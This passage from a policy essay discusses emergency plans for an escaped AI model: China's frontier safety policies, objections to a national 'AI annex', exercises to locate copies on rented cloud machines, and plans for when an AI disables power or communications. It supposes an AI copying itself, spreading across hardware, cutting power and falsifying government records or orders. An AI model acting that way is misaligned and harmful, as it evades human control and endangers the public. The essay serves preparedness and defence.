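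*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI in September 2025. The committee's guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They are the nearest thing China has to an AI annex, but they are mainly for companies that run AI services and would be less useful to an official looking for a copy of a model on someone else's computers. The national plan lists AI among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", but this does not establish who would shut down an escaped model.

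Zhang and colleagues want China to make frontier safety policies compulsory. Under these policies, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits in advance to specific precautions for any model that crosses a threshold. If tests showed that a model could copy itself, for instance, the developer might have to protect its weights better before continuing. Zhang and colleagues place these policies in the first two phases and compare their aim to that of fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. For the response, they suggest that companies restrict access to a dangerous model and that computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread.

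They have good reason to want legal requirements. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Chinese regulators can act quickly within organisations that the state controls. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This is weaker evidence that they could stop a model running on rented machines abroad, because they could not simply tell the owner what to do.

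### Objections to an AI annex

Emergency managers have little time for planning, and an AI may never escape. A small town with one part-time planner should almost certainly spend that planner's time on floods. But the town doesn't need to know how to trace an AI model, since one national annex could cover the search. The town's existing annexes for cyber incidents and power cuts would cover most of what its residents needed. The national annex would also help against criminals who ran an AI system on rented computers, so it could be useful even if no AI escaped.

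The annex would also go out of date. The nuclear annex went seven years between editions, while expert judgement on whether AI models could copy themselves changed in eight months. Planners could keep the main text to duties and decisions, and put telephone numbers and technical procedures in attachments that staff revise every few months. They could also use what FEMA calls branching and give each kind of AI escape its own set of options, as a hurricane annex does for different storm tracks. This would make the annex last longer, but somebody would still have to pay for the revisions.

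A more serious objection comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who studied plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war in *Mission Improbable*. He concluded that some were "fantasy documents", which had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations that wrote them. The US Postal Service, for example, had a plan for nuclear war that set out who would replace dead managers. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the plans made a company owned by the oil industry responsible for the first response, but some of the aircraft and chemicals it needed were as far away as Arizona.

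An AI annex could easily become such a document, especially if it relied on the developer to lead the search. The danger may be greatest just after an incident. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports on the lessons of a disaster often serve to prove that someone in authority has "done something". An annex that officials rushed out after the next AI breach might have the same purpose.

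Clarke's cases show that officials need a way to find out whether their plans are useless. They do not show that most plans are, because Clarke chose striking cases. Officials could place a harmless test program on 20 rented machines at several cloud providers, start the exercise on a Sunday night without warning, and count how many copies the team found by morning. If the team found only 12 of the 20, the annex would not yet work. The annex should also admit what nobody can do, such as remove a model from millions of home computers. No exercise of this kind would show that a team could do that.

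Even a realistic annex may give people jobs that they have no means to do, as Louisiana's evacuation plan did before Katrina. Planners can reduce this risk by listing the staff, money and legal power each instruction needs, and marking any that are missing. A legislature that wants to fill those gaps can use the list. But nothing in the annex model stops ministers from publishing the annex, taking credit for it and leaving the gaps unfilled for years.

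### If the general system fails

An annex is short because it relies on the general plan for everything it doesn't cover. That approach stops working if the AI system disables the communications, electricity or staff that the general plan depends on.

Mutual aid is a simple example. If a disaster strikes five American states, the other 45 can send help, which is nine helpers for each state in trouble. If an AI system cuts off the power in 40 states, only ten can help, or one for every four in trouble. Those ten might also keep their crews at home in case they were next. FEMA anticipates part of this problem in its nuclear annex, warning that some responders will themselves be victims and that communications may fail for a long time. But even a nuclear explosion leaves most of the country physically undamaged.

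An AI system inside the government's networks could do subtler damage, such as altering the list of known copies or sending a false order to reconnect a data centre. The people using the annex would then be following instructions they could not trust.

A separate AI plan would not solve this by itself, because its staff would also need electricity and a way to communicate. A small group of responders would need equipment that worked without the general system: their own radios and generators, clean computers that had never been on the official network, and printed orders that let them act if they could not reach their superiors. The responders could keep this equipment under either an annex or a dedicated plan, but they would have to practise with the ordinary networks switched off.
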